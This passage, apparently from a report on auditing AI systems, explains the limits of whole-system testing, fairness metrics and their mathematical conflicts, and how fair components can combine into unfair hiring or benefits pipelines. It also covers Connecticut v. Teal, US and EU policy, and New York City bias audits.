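System tests alone can also be inconclusive, because agent teams vary from run to run. Richard and colleagues report that for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the claimed effects were smaller than the variation between repeated runs. They recommend measuring that variation first, then testing the assembled system with different structures and coordination rules. They also recommend reassessing the system whenever someone adds or replaces an agent, even if the new agent has passed its own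 tests.

They think testers can use these methods to support narrow claims, such as that an agent is reliable in one defined role, but not a general claim that the system is safe. This is a sensible limit. The benefits office could reasonably say that its agents handle employees' standard payslips correctly, while sending claims from self-employed people to a caseworker until it has tested the agents on those too.

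### The cost of testing only the whole

Testing only the complete system avoids assumptions about how components combine, but ruling out rare failures takes many trials. If a system fails at a rate *p*, its chance of passing *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* close to 3/*n*, so after *n* trials with no failures, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

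| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

If the system fails once, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000. The trials also have to resemble actual use and be independent, so 30,000 near-copies of the same claim would not be enough. An office that wanted the same assurance for one small group of claimants would need 30,000 trials with that group. An update to any component could make the old results irrelevant.

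If investigators needed two hours to establish the truth about each claim, 30,000 claims would take 60,000 hours, or roughly 35 years of work for one person. Testing the whole system often enough is not feasible when failures are as rare as one in a billion.

Component tests can reduce the number of trials needed to verify a system, but only if the components fail independently. Suppose a forged bank statement gets through only if both a forgery detector and a caseworker miss it. If each catches all of 300 forgeries, the office can be 95% confident that each misses fewer than 1 in 100. Assuming independence, multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 10,000 for the whole system, after 600 trials instead of the 30,000 needed to test it directly. But if the forgeries that fool the detector also fool people, as many as 1 in 100 could get through.

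The office can do better by testing the caseworker on the detector's mistakes. It could run 30,000 generated forgeries through the detector, which takes little effort, and mix the ones it misses into the caseworker's normal work. If the detector misses 300 and the caseworker catches them all, the office has good evidence for a combined miss rate of about 1 in 10,000, and the caseworker has examined only 300 forgeries. The office no longer has to assume that the detector and the caseworker make mistakes independently, although the generated forgeries still have to resemble real ones.

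Whole-system tests are also poor at locating faults. The benefits office could attribute the lower recall with real scans to its document reader only because it had already tested the risk model and threshold without the reader. The office could not have known from the system's recall alone whether to replace the reader, retrain the model or change the threshold.

Detailed logs help, but as Richard and colleagues note, a log shows which components were involved in a failure, not which one caused it. They suggest recording everything that passes between the components so that testers can replay a failed run and change one thing at a time. They also suggest planting known errors at the handovers between agents to see how far each error spreads and whether anything stops it.

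The benefits office could do this with the claims its software sorted wrongly, replacing the reader's incomes with the correct ones and running each claim again. A claim that now comes out right went wrong because of a misreading, while one that still comes out wrong points to a fault in the model or the threshold. Some errors could be fixed in more than one way. If the reader overstated an income by €50 and pushed the claim just over the threshold, either a more accurate reader or a slightly higher threshold would have prevented the error, and the office would have to decide which to change.

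## Which measures go beyond accuracy, and what do they measure?

Overall accuracy is an average, so a large group can hide what happens to a small one. Suppose the benefits office takes the 1,000 claims from its first test and splits them by where the claimant was born. The risk model and threshold still sort 91% of claims correctly, but the errors are uneven:

| | Born in the country | Born abroad | All |
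|---|---|---|---|
| Misstated, picked | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Misstated, not picked | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Correct, picked | 36 | 34 | 70 |
| Correct, not picked | 684 | 146 | 830 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

People born abroad made a fifth of all claims but nearly half of the correct claims that the software picked. Income is misstated in 10% of claims both from people born abroad and from everyone else, but the model is worse at distinguishing correct claims from misstated ones when the claimant was born abroad.

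### Comparing groups

Auditors can measure this unevenness in several ways.

| Measure | Formula | Born in the country | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup accuracy | Claims sorted correctly / all claims | 752/800 = 94% | 158/200 = 79% |
| Selection rate | Claims with the favourable outcome (not picked) / all claims | 696/800 = 87% | 154/200 = 77% |
| False positive rate | Correct claims picked / all correct claims | 36/720 = 5% | 34/180 = 18.9% |
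| False negative rate, or miss rate | Misstated claims not picked / all misstated claims | 12/80 = 15% | 8/20 = 40% |
| Calibration at scores near 0.8 | Misstated claims with that score / all claims with that score | 28/40 = 70% | 6/20 = 30% |

The selection-rate ratio is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by the most favoured group's rate. Here it is 77% / 87%, or 0.89. Under the four-fifths rule for hiring in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) restated the rule in terms of a classifier's error rates.

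The office would pass this test, although an honest claimant born abroad is almost four times as likely to face a review. The ratio doesn't reflect whether the decisions were right. It also depends on which outcome the office counts. The software picks 13% of one group's claims and 23% of the other's, so counting the picked claims gives a ratio of 0.57.

Equal error rates are a stricter test because both the false positive rate and the miss rate must match across groups. The office fails on both, though the 40% miss rate is based on only 20 claims.

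Calibration is a property of a system's scores rather than of the cases it selects. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines a score as well calibrated if it reflects the same likelihood of the outcome regardless of the person's group. Developers often also want a score of 0.8 to mean an 80% chance. The office's scores meet neither definition. If two claimants from different groups both score 0.8, a caseworker should be fairly suspicious of one and expect the other to be honest.

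All of these comparisons require the office to know each person's group, but many agencies don't record race or ethnicity. A participant in GAO's 2020 forum suggested estimating them with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which uses a person's surname and address to calculate the probability that they belong to each group. These estimates can be wrong, which adds error to the comparison.

Robustness measures how well performance holds up when conditions change. The office's software, for example, kept seven-eighths of its recall when real scans replaced hand-typed incomes. One participant in GAO's forum doubted that current tests could give enough confidence to support strong robustness requirements. Where tests can't give that confidence, GAO suggests relying less on the AI, supervising it more closely or redesigning it to make it easier to test.

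### Why the measures conflict

An office might want to satisfy all of these measures at once. When the groups differ in how common misstatement is, it usually can't.

Suppose the office processes 1,000 claims from the north of the country, where 20% are misstated, and 1,000 from the south, where 40% are. It wants a precision of 80% and a miss rate of 20% in both regions.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
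| Misstated claims | 200 | 400 |
| Misstated claims picked (80% of them) | 160 | 320 |
| Correct claims picked (a fifth of all picks) | 40 | 80 |
| All correct claims | 800 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 13.3% |

The south has twice as many true positives, so at the same precision it must have twice as many false positives. Those fall on a smaller number of honest people. Chouldechova expresses this as an identity that holds for any classifier, where *p* is the base rate (here, the share of claims that are misstated), PPV is precision, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates:

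FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for the north and 0.667 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 13.3% for the south. If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

The office could lower the south's rate to 5% by picking only 30 correct claims there. If it kept precision at 80%, it could pick only 120 misstated claims, and the miss rate would rise to 70%. If it still caught 320 misstated claims, precision in the south would be 91%, which would require a model that works better in the south than in the north.

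Chouldechova derived the identity to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a high-risk label was equally precise for both groups. Both claims were correct, and the identity shows that equal precision rules out equal error rates when groups reoffend at different rates. In data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants reoffended within two years, compared with 39% of white defendants.

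Kleinberg and colleagues showed a similar problem with calibrated scores. Unless the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly, the average score will differ between groups for reoffenders, non-reoffenders, or both.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the drawbacks of equalising error rates. It uses a calibrated score for two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. With a threshold of 0.5 for both, the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%, and the miss rates are 28.2% and 52.6%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.3 raises its false positive rate to 26.9% and cuts its miss rate to 26.6%, close to the first group's rates. Innocent people in the first group are no better off, because their false positive rate doesn't change. The rule also now treats two people with a score of 0.4 differently because of their group, and by Chouldechova's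 identity, precision in the second group falls from 68.5% to about 54%.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) objects to false positive rates as a measure of fairness, partly because they depend on who else is in the group. Suppose the benefits office receives another 180 straightforward, correct claims from people born abroad and selects none of them for review. The group's false positive rate halves to 9.4%, although the same 34 people still face a wrongful review. Making predictions worse can also lower a group's rate. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) makes a philosophical case against the same measure.

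These objections are good reasons not to make equal false positive rates a target, but they are weaker reasons not to compare the rates. At the benefits office the base rates are equal, so the gap between 5% and 18.9% is not mathematically inevitable, and the office should find out what causes it.

The choice of measure should also depend on how the output is used. Calibration matters most if caseworkers read the scores, while false positive rates matter more if being picked delays someone's payment. Chouldechova notes that some risk scores are used to direct people to support instead of punishment. If the office offered the people it picked help with the claim form, honest claimants might welcome a high false positive rate.

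### From bias to equity

A bias measure compares a system's errors or outcomes between groups. An equity measure assesses whether people's outcomes are fair given their individual circumstances. Suppose a review delays payment by 28 days. Chouldechova shows that when everyone selected receives the same penalty, the average extra penalty for innocent people in one group is that penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. Honest claimants born abroad would therefore wait about 28 × 13.9%, or 3.9 days, longer on average. This difference in waiting time is still a bias measure, though in a more meaningful unit. To measure equity, the office would also have to find out which claimants have savings to live on and which miss their rent.

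Audit texts rarely separate equity from bias. GAO's performance practices mention equity without defining it. The only test they suggest for inequities is accuracy for each demographic group, which measures bias. A forum participant recommended judging data against the organisation's own definition of bias, which lets the agency under audit choose its own standard.

Some researchers think numbers can capture concepts such as fairness well enough to be useful. In *Responsible AI measures dataset for ethics evaluation of AI systems*, Rismani, Davis and colleagues (2025) point out that governments already measure economic health through employment and social inequality through the gender wage gap. A published figure also gives outsiders something to dispute. But Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and warns that a tool that meets a fairness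 criterion can still do disproportionate harm, depending on how people use it. Jacobs and Wallach argue that common fairness metrics blur the distinction between fairness and the chosen way of measuring it.

The wage gap is a helpful comparison for both sides because almost everyone accepts the figure, but people still argue about how much of the gap is unfair. An auditor can reasonably require an office to report the extra 3.9 days, but whoever answers to the public should decide whether that delay is acceptable.

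### When the output is text

A language model that drafts letters doesn't sort cases into categories, so its output has no confusion matrix. Testers have to count features of the text instead. They can change a single detail in the input, such as the claimant's name, and compare the results. The benefits office could generate 500 pairs of refusal letters this way and count how often the letters for each name mention the right to appeal. Testers can also have the model complete sentences about different groups and count the offensive completions, which is how the HONEST score works.

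Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of political bias that uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in each pair ask for the same kind of help, but from opposite political viewpoints, and a grading model judges whether the two answers are equally thorough and engaged.

| Model | Even-handed answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
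| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

A model can treat both sides alike by giving each a one-sided answer. The test also counted how often answers acknowledged opposing views, which Claude Opus 4.1 did in 46% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 28%. The main grader was a Claude model, which is a reason for caution about small differences between companies. The developers have since released newer models.

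*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in actual use showed signs of political bias. That is a percentage of all replies, including those about recipes and spreadsheets, so it is a poor measure of how the model handles political questions.

### What researchers have chosen to measure

*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collects 791 measures of ethical principles from 257 computing papers published between 2011 and 2023. Nearly half of the measures concern fairness. The paper also records which part of the AI system each measure assesses, and some assess more than one.

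| Part assessed | Share of measures |
|---|---|
| Model | 57.3% |
| Output | 42.6% |
| Interaction between user and output | 25.4% |
| Data | 16.2% |
| Full system | About 3% |

The last figure is an estimate from the review's breakdown by type of harm, which implies about 22 full-system measures. Fifteen of those are sustainability measures, such as total energy consumption. Energy use is easy to add up across components, but unfairness isn't, because a later component can cancel or worsen an earlier one's bias.

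Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had traced a component-level measurement to a harm that users experienced. Tracing one at the benefits office would mean following the 34 honest claimants born abroad past the caseworker to see how many lost money. Most of the papers were proposing measures and had no users to follow, so the finding does not show that component measures are useless. It does mean that an office whose model has a good fairness score has little published evidence that its claimants are better off.

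Only 26.9% of the measures had an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of the papers that gave one discussed what threshold to use. The review leaves out work from outside computing and work published after 2023, which includes most tests of today's language models.

### Should governments require these measures?

GAO's 2021 framework was consistent with federal policy at the time. A federal document on GovInfo cites presidential orders on racial equity from 2021 and 2023, and the 2023 order set goals for the use of AI. The White House has reversed that policy since 2025.

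In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, which is when a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. The order did not repeal the underlying law, and workers can still sue over disparate impact. The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which contain the four-fifths rule, were still in the federal code in June 2026. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration also instructed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk framework.

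The administration does want political bias measured. Another order from July 2025 restricts agencies to language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and lists diversity, equity and inclusion among the agendas to keep out, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). The White House budget office explained how to apply the order in a December 2025 memo, Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Vendors must measure and disclose their models' political bias, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, according to GovExec (2025), and the Department of Energy (2026) has added the principles to its purchasing guidance. The memo covers only language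 models, so it would not apply to a risk model that scores benefit claims.

Some states and cities still regulate unequal outcomes. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish selection-rate ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but it sets no minimum ratio. An Illinois law against discriminatory effects of AI in employment has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the AI Law Tracker.

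Colorado went further in 2024, with a law against algorithmic discrimination that placed duties on developers. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) explains that the state repealed and replaced that law in May 2026. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new version as focusing more on the technology's results than on the technology itself. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding, and asks for another twelve months. The start may be slow in any case, since Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid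 Lawsuit* that enforcement was on hold after the AI company xAI challenged the earlier law in court.

In a policy statement proposed in July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) also argues that companies may deceive consumers if they distort a model's outputs for undisclosed ideological ends, and that federal law overrides conflicting state laws. It cites Colorado's original act as an example, although the state had already replaced it. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) notes that the proposal emphasises disclosure and does not ban such distortion outright. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, reply that the government may not make itself the judge of what is true.

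The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and to document the metrics they use for potentially discriminatory impacts. The Act sets no numerical limit. These duties were postponed along with those on human supervision, so many providers have until December 2027 to comply.

The best argument against requiring such measures is that they push organisations to treat people differently by group. An employer who fears a ratio below 0.8 may adjust its decisions to raise it, and the example with two thresholds shows that equalising error rates can require treating groups differently. This argument is strong against a fixed limit, but much weaker against a duty to measure and publish, as in New York City.

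The FTC's concern about accuracy also applies less to the benefits office than it might seem. Among claims scored near 0.8, 30% of those from people born abroad are misstated, compared with 70% of other claims. Correcting those scores would make them both fairer and more accurate, and the office would not know they needed correcting without comparing the groups.

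## Can fair components make an unfair system?

Suppose the benefits office corrected its risk model so that it made errors equally often for claimants born in the country and claimants born abroad. The claims process as a whole could still treat the two groups differently, because the office would have checked only one component, and fairness, like accuracy, depends on how the components combine.

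### Two adverts competing for one space

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) studies systems built from classifiers that are each fair when used alone. It mainly uses individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for a given task have similar chances of each outcome. Measures based on selection rates or error rates instead compare group averages.

To apply the standard, someone first has to give every pair of people a distance between 0 and 1 for the task, where 0 means that the two are equally suited to it. If a classifier gives person *u* the favourable outcome with probability pᵤ, it is individually fair when, for every pair *u* and *v*,

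|pᵤ − pᵥ| ≤ distance between *u* and *v*

Two people at a distance of 0.1 may have chances of 0.5 and 0.6, but not 0.5 and 0.7. Two people at a distance of 0 must have the same chance. The definition does not specify who sets the distances, which makes it hard to use in practice.

Now suppose a website has space for one advert, and two advertisers want it, one recruiting for a job and the other selling household goods. Ana and Ben are equally suited to the job, so the job advertiser's classifier picks each of them with probability 0.5. Ana has just moved house and Ben has not, so the goods advertiser picks Ana with probability 0.8 and Ben with probability 0.2. That is also fair, as long as the distance between them for household goods is at least 0.6. If both advertisers pick the same person, the goods advertiser pays more and gets the space.

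Ana sees the job advert only if the goods advertiser does not pick her and the job advertiser does. The probability is (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.1. For Ben it is (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.4. Ben is four times as likely to see the advert, although he and Ana are equally suited to the job and neither advertiser broke the rule.

Dwork and Ilvento's first theorem generalises this example. For any two tasks, apart from trivial cases, there are classifiers that are individually fair alone but break the standard for at least one task when they compete, whatever rule decides who wins. Their proof sketch takes the simple case in which one task always wins. Let pᵤ and pᵥ be the two people's chances of selection for the winning task, and let *q* be their shared chance for the losing one. The gap between them on the losing task is then

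(1 − pᵤ)*q* − (1 − pᵥ)*q* = *q*(pᵥ − pᵤ)

For Ana and Ben this is 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −0.3, whereas a fair system would have no gap. The gap disappears only if *q* is zero or the winning task treats both people alike.

The theorem guarantees only that some fair classifiers form an unfair system when combined. But the conditions in the example are ordinary. Dwork and Ilvento cite Lambrecht and Tucker's study of adverts that were meant to be gender-neutral but reached men and women unevenly because other advertisers competed heavily for certain groups' attention.

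One of their repairs, RandomizeThenClassify, has the website choose one advertiser at random, with the same odds for every visitor, and then run only that advertiser's classifier. If the website chooses by coin toss, Ana and Ben each see the job advert with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The website can do this without retraining either classifier or asking the advertisers to cooperate.

The coin toss reduces the number of adverts the website shows. Under the old rule, Ana saw one of the two adverts with probability 0.9 and Ben with probability 0.6, an average of 1.5 adverts per pair of visits. With the coin toss, the probabilities are 0.65 and 0.35, an average of 1.0. A website paid by the advert would lose a third of its income from these two visitors, so it is unlikely to adopt the repair unless someone requires it.

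### When group averages hide the problem

The job advertiser might notice that too few women see its advert and offer more money to reach them. Dwork and Ilvento warn that this can make men and women equally likely, on average, to see the advert and still leave some women out. Suppose there are 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women, 50 of the women are new mothers, and the goods advertiser outbids everyone for new mothers. None of those 50 women would see the job advert.

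| | Men | Women without a new baby | New mothers | All women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| See the job advert at first | 40 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| See it after the higher bids | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The higher bids bring the rate for women up to the men's 40%, but no new mother sees the advert. The job advertiser would struggle to discover this, because employers often don't have data on who is a parent and may not be allowed to collect it. But the goods advertiser has a legitimate reason to look for parents. The information needed to find the unfairness is therefore in a different component from the one whose advert is shown unfairly.

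Unfairness can also arise when all the components do the same task. Suppose two students are at a distance of 0.1, so the standard allows their chances of admission to differ by at most 10 points. Every college admits one with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.3, so each college is fair. If both students apply to the same two colleges, their chances of at least one place are 36% and 51%, a gap of 15 points. With 20 colleges the gap would shrink to about 1 point, because both would almost certainly get in somewhere. Dwork and Ilvento also found that if every student already has at least an even chance of a place somewhere, adding another fair college that gives every student at least an even chance keeps the system fair.

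They conclude that testing individual components is not enough to show whether a system is fair or unfair. An auditor also has to decide which outcome matters. For the students it is probably a place at any college, and for the benefits office's claimants it is the payment, not the score.

### Hiring in stages

Hiring usually involves several decisions in a row, and small differences between groups compound. Suppose an employer screens CVs and then interviews those who pass. At each stage, group B's pass rate is 80% of group A's, which just meets the four-fifths rule.

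| | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | |
| Pass the CV screening | 50 | 40 | 0.80 |
| Pass the interview | 25 of 50 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 0.80 |
| Pass both, out of all applicants | 25% | 16% | 0.64 |

A third stage with the same ratio would bring the overall ratio to 0.51. An employer who bought each stage from a different vendor could have a satisfactory report for every stage and still hire from one group at about half the rate of the other.

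Even if two groups pass every test at the same rate, they can be accepted at different rates when each test is assessed on all applicants separately. Suppose an employer gives 100 people from each group a reasoning test and a typing test, and accepts those who pass both. Each test passes 50 people from each group. In group A, the same 50 people pass both. In group B, the results are unrelated, so only 25 pass both. The employer therefore accepts 50% of group A and 25% of group B. In *Deconstructing Disparate Impact*, Paetzold and Willborn use the term "concurrence" for the complications that arise when an employer screens with two or more practices, and show that these complications make it harder to decide what caused a disparity.

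An auditor could find this gap by scoring the second test only on people who passed the first. If the typing test came second, it would pass all 50 remaining people in group A but only 25 of the 50 in group B. If the employer reversed the order, the reasoning test would appear to be at fault instead. The gap comes from combining the tests, so neither vendor could remove it by making its own pass rates equal.

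In *Fair Pipelines*, Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017) worked out when fairness carries through two stages. They start from equal opportunity, where qualified people have the same chance of success whatever their group. Their version allows a preference for the minority, whose qualified members must have at least (1 + ε) times the chance of qualified people from the majority. If the interview stage meets this with a factor of (1 + ε) and the hiring stage with (1 + δ), the whole process meets it with a factor of (1 + ε)(1 + δ). The factors multiply because a qualified person's chance of getting the job is their chance of an interview times their chance of an offer after it.

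They illustrate this with an example in which 100 applicants, 10 of them from a minority, compete for 20 interviews and 2 jobs. The minority and majority applicants are equally well qualified.

| Minority's relative chance at each stage | Minority interviews expected | Minority hires expected |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times for interviews, equal for jobs | 5 | 0.5 |
| Equal for interviews, 3 times for jobs | 2 | 0.5 |
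| 3 times for interviews, one third for jobs | 5 | 0.2 |

The expected number of hires is the same whichever stage has the preference. In the last row, a company could publish impressive interview figures and still hire no more minority applicants than with no preference. US law limits how an employer may create such a preference. Since 1991, federal law has banned adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race or sex.

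The multiplication assumes that the interview stage is fair to people who are qualified for the *job*, not just to people who look qualified for an interview. Bower and colleagues themselves call this assumption troublesome. Suppose each group has 100 people who could do the job well, but 80 in group A and 40 in group B have a good CV, because fewer people in group B got advice on writing one. The screening passes every good CV, so it is fair by its own criterion. The interviewers then hire half of the people they see from each group, so the employer hires 40 capable people from group A and 20 from group B, although both stages look fair.

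Making a screening stage fair would require knowing which applicants can do the job, which the employer may learn only later. It is more realistic to assume this information is available when one organisation runs both stages and can trace its good employees back to their applications. A later stage also cannot always correct for an earlier one. For example, if the screening lets through only one minority candidate, the interviewers can hire at most one minority candidate.

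### When the outcome depends on who else is there

Sometimes a person's result depends on the other people who reach the same stage. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) gives the example of a company that picks a team for a project and later promotes the best performer on it. The paper proves that two stages can each be individually fair while the result is as unfair as possible.

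Fair components can make an unfair system. For example, ten equally good candidates form two fixed teams of five, and a company tosses a coin to decide which team to hire. Each person has a 50% chance, so the selection is fair. The manager then gives everyone on the hired team the same bonus, which is fair within the team. But the manager pays the full bonus if the first team is hired and nothing if the second is, so members of the first team have a 50% chance of a bonus and members of the second have none.

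The same problem can arise under more realistic policies. A company might always put minority employees on a team with a more experienced colleague, either to give them a mentor or to keep them from ever being the best performer. Either way, their chance of promotion falls. An auditor who checked each step separately would find that employees had equal chances of joining a team and that the best performer was always promoted. Dwork and colleagues show that a company could fairly easily build such a process on purpose.

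An audit of the whole process would catch the unfairness in outcomes, but they argue against relying on that alone because it gives the designers of each stage little guidance. A company that had proved one complete process fair would also have to prove it again whenever it changed its pay policy. Their alternative resembles the contracts that engineers write between components. The company lists in advance the kinds of promotion or pay rule it might use. The selection stage then gives similar people similar chances of joining each kind of team, so that any rule on the list treats them similarly. Managers keep some freedom to change rules later, but only within the list, and the method still requires an agreed measure of how similar people are.

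### An exam in Connecticut

Conversely, an unfair component can be part of a process whose overall figures look good. The best-known legal dispute about this is the U.S. Supreme Court case *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), which concerned a written exam, not AI.

Four Black employees of a Connecticut state agency had worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years. To keep the job, they first had to pass an exam, which 329 candidates took in December 1978. All four failed. They sued under Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, arguing that the exam excluded a disproportionate number of Black candidates and was unrelated to the job. More than a year later, and about a month before the trial, the state promoted 46 of the candidates who had passed. It considered their past work and their supervisors' recommendations, and took steps to ensure that a significant number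 of those promoted were from minorities.

| | Black candidates | White candidates | Ratio, Black to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the exam | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted, out of those who passed | 11 (42.3%) | 35 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
| Promoted, out of all who took the exam | 22.9% | 13.5% | 1.70 |

The exam failed the four-fifths rule, while the whole process favoured Black candidates. The state argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defence. The Court rejected that argument, five to four. Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, relied on the wording of Title VII, which forbids practices that deprive "any individual" of employment opportunities because of race. The four employees never reached the second stage, so the state's preference there did not help them. The state could still win only by showing that the exam measured skills a supervisor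 needs.

Justice Powell's dissent faulted the majority for accepting the employees' inconsistent reasoning. A claim of disparate impact uses group figures instead of evidence about how the employer treated a particular person. Powell reasoned that if employees may prove discrimination with group figures from one stage, the employer should be allowed to answer with group figures from the whole process. He also predicted that employers would drop tests or resort to quotas, because proving that a test relates to the job is expensive.

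The agency's promotions did not disadvantage Black candidates as a group, and Powell's argument is persuasive on that question. It is weaker as a reason to ignore the exam. If the exam did not measure the skills of a supervisor, it removed 22 Black and 53 white candidates for no good reason. Only a component test could reveal that, and later promotions could not undo it for any of them.

Federal enforcement agencies had taken a middle position in the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. They would not usually act against one component of a selection process if the whole process had no adverse impact. But they described this as a choice about where to direct their effort, and left individuals free to sue over the component.

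Powell also pointed out that an employer could get around the ruling by mixing the test score into a single overall decision instead of using the test as a pass-or-fail barrier, which would leave no separate stage to challenge. The U.S. Supreme Court later addressed a similar worry in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust*. If the law covered only standardised tests, an employer could escape it by adding a brief interview and still give the test almost as much weight as it liked. The Court therefore extended disparate-impact claims to subjective judgements.

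In 1991, Congress addressed employment decisions that combine several elements. *Unlawful employment practices* (1995), the section of the U.S. Code that includes the 1991 changes, requires a person who sues to show that each particular practice they challenge causes a disparate impact. A court may treat the whole decision process as one practice only if the person shows that its elements are "not capable of separation for analysis".

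This fits some AI tools poorly. If a vendor's program combines a CV, a video interview and a puzzle into one score, an applicant sees only the score and may claim that the elements are inseparable. The vendor could probably separate them in an afternoon by changing one input at a time, but the applicant would need access to the program to do the same. The reasoning and typing tests pose a different problem, because they are easy to separate but neither causes a disparity alone. The way the statute is applied may also change. Morenoff (2026) describes a June 2026 Justice Department opinion that the prevailing reading of Title VII on disparate impact exceeds federal power.

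### What New York City's audits measure

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of certain automated hiring and promotion tools. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool needs an audit if an employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer who gives the tool's score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight would therefore appear to need no audit.

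For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates selection-rate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. In the agency's example, a CV-screening tool selected 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, so women's selection rate was 0.979 times men's. An employer needs an audit even for a tool used only for early screening, but the audit only has to cover that stage and doesn't have to follow applicants to the job offer.

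The audit may not measure the tool as the employer uses it. One reason is that, for tools that give scores, the auditor calculates what share of each group scores above the median of all applicants, but employers rarely interview half of those who apply. Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, and 50 in each group score above the median. The ratio of the two groups' rates is then a perfect 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of them belong to one group, the ratio is 4 / 16, or 0.25.

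The second is that an auditor may pool data from several employers. An employer can rely on pooled results if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose one company's settings advance 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and another's advance 30 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women. Each company has a ratio of 0.5, but together they advance 90 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, so both could publish a ratio of 1. Pooling helps when a single employer has too few applicants for a reliable result, but the employer's own figures should appear next to the pooled ones.

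For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for the published results. By early November 2024, they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although nearly all of these companies use software to track applicants.

In 53% of the audits, at least one group had a ratio below 0.8. This figure overstates the problem, because each audit compares many groups and some are tiny. In the city agency's example, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women, and the tool selected 7 of the 17. One more selection would have raised their ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024), collected 13 reports with 386 ratios. Gerchick and colleagues note that 96% of those ratios were above 0.8, which leaves about one per report that was not.

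Missing data are a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the calculations left out some people the tool had assessed because the auditor did not know their race or sex. If a tool selected 40 of 100 known members of a group, and another 100 applicants were of unknown race, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. Gerchick and colleagues recalculated the published ratios on the assumption that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, which is more plausible, 28% of the ratios were below 0.8.

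Some reports contained no information about real applicants. The law allows test data when there are too few real cases, and 16% of the reports used it. Some auditors had generated the applicants' scores at random, so those scores can't be used to evaluate the tool. Gerchick and colleagues add that even a good audit of one tool is incomplete, because applicants are usually assessed by several connected tools and by people, and some avoid the automated stages through personal contacts.

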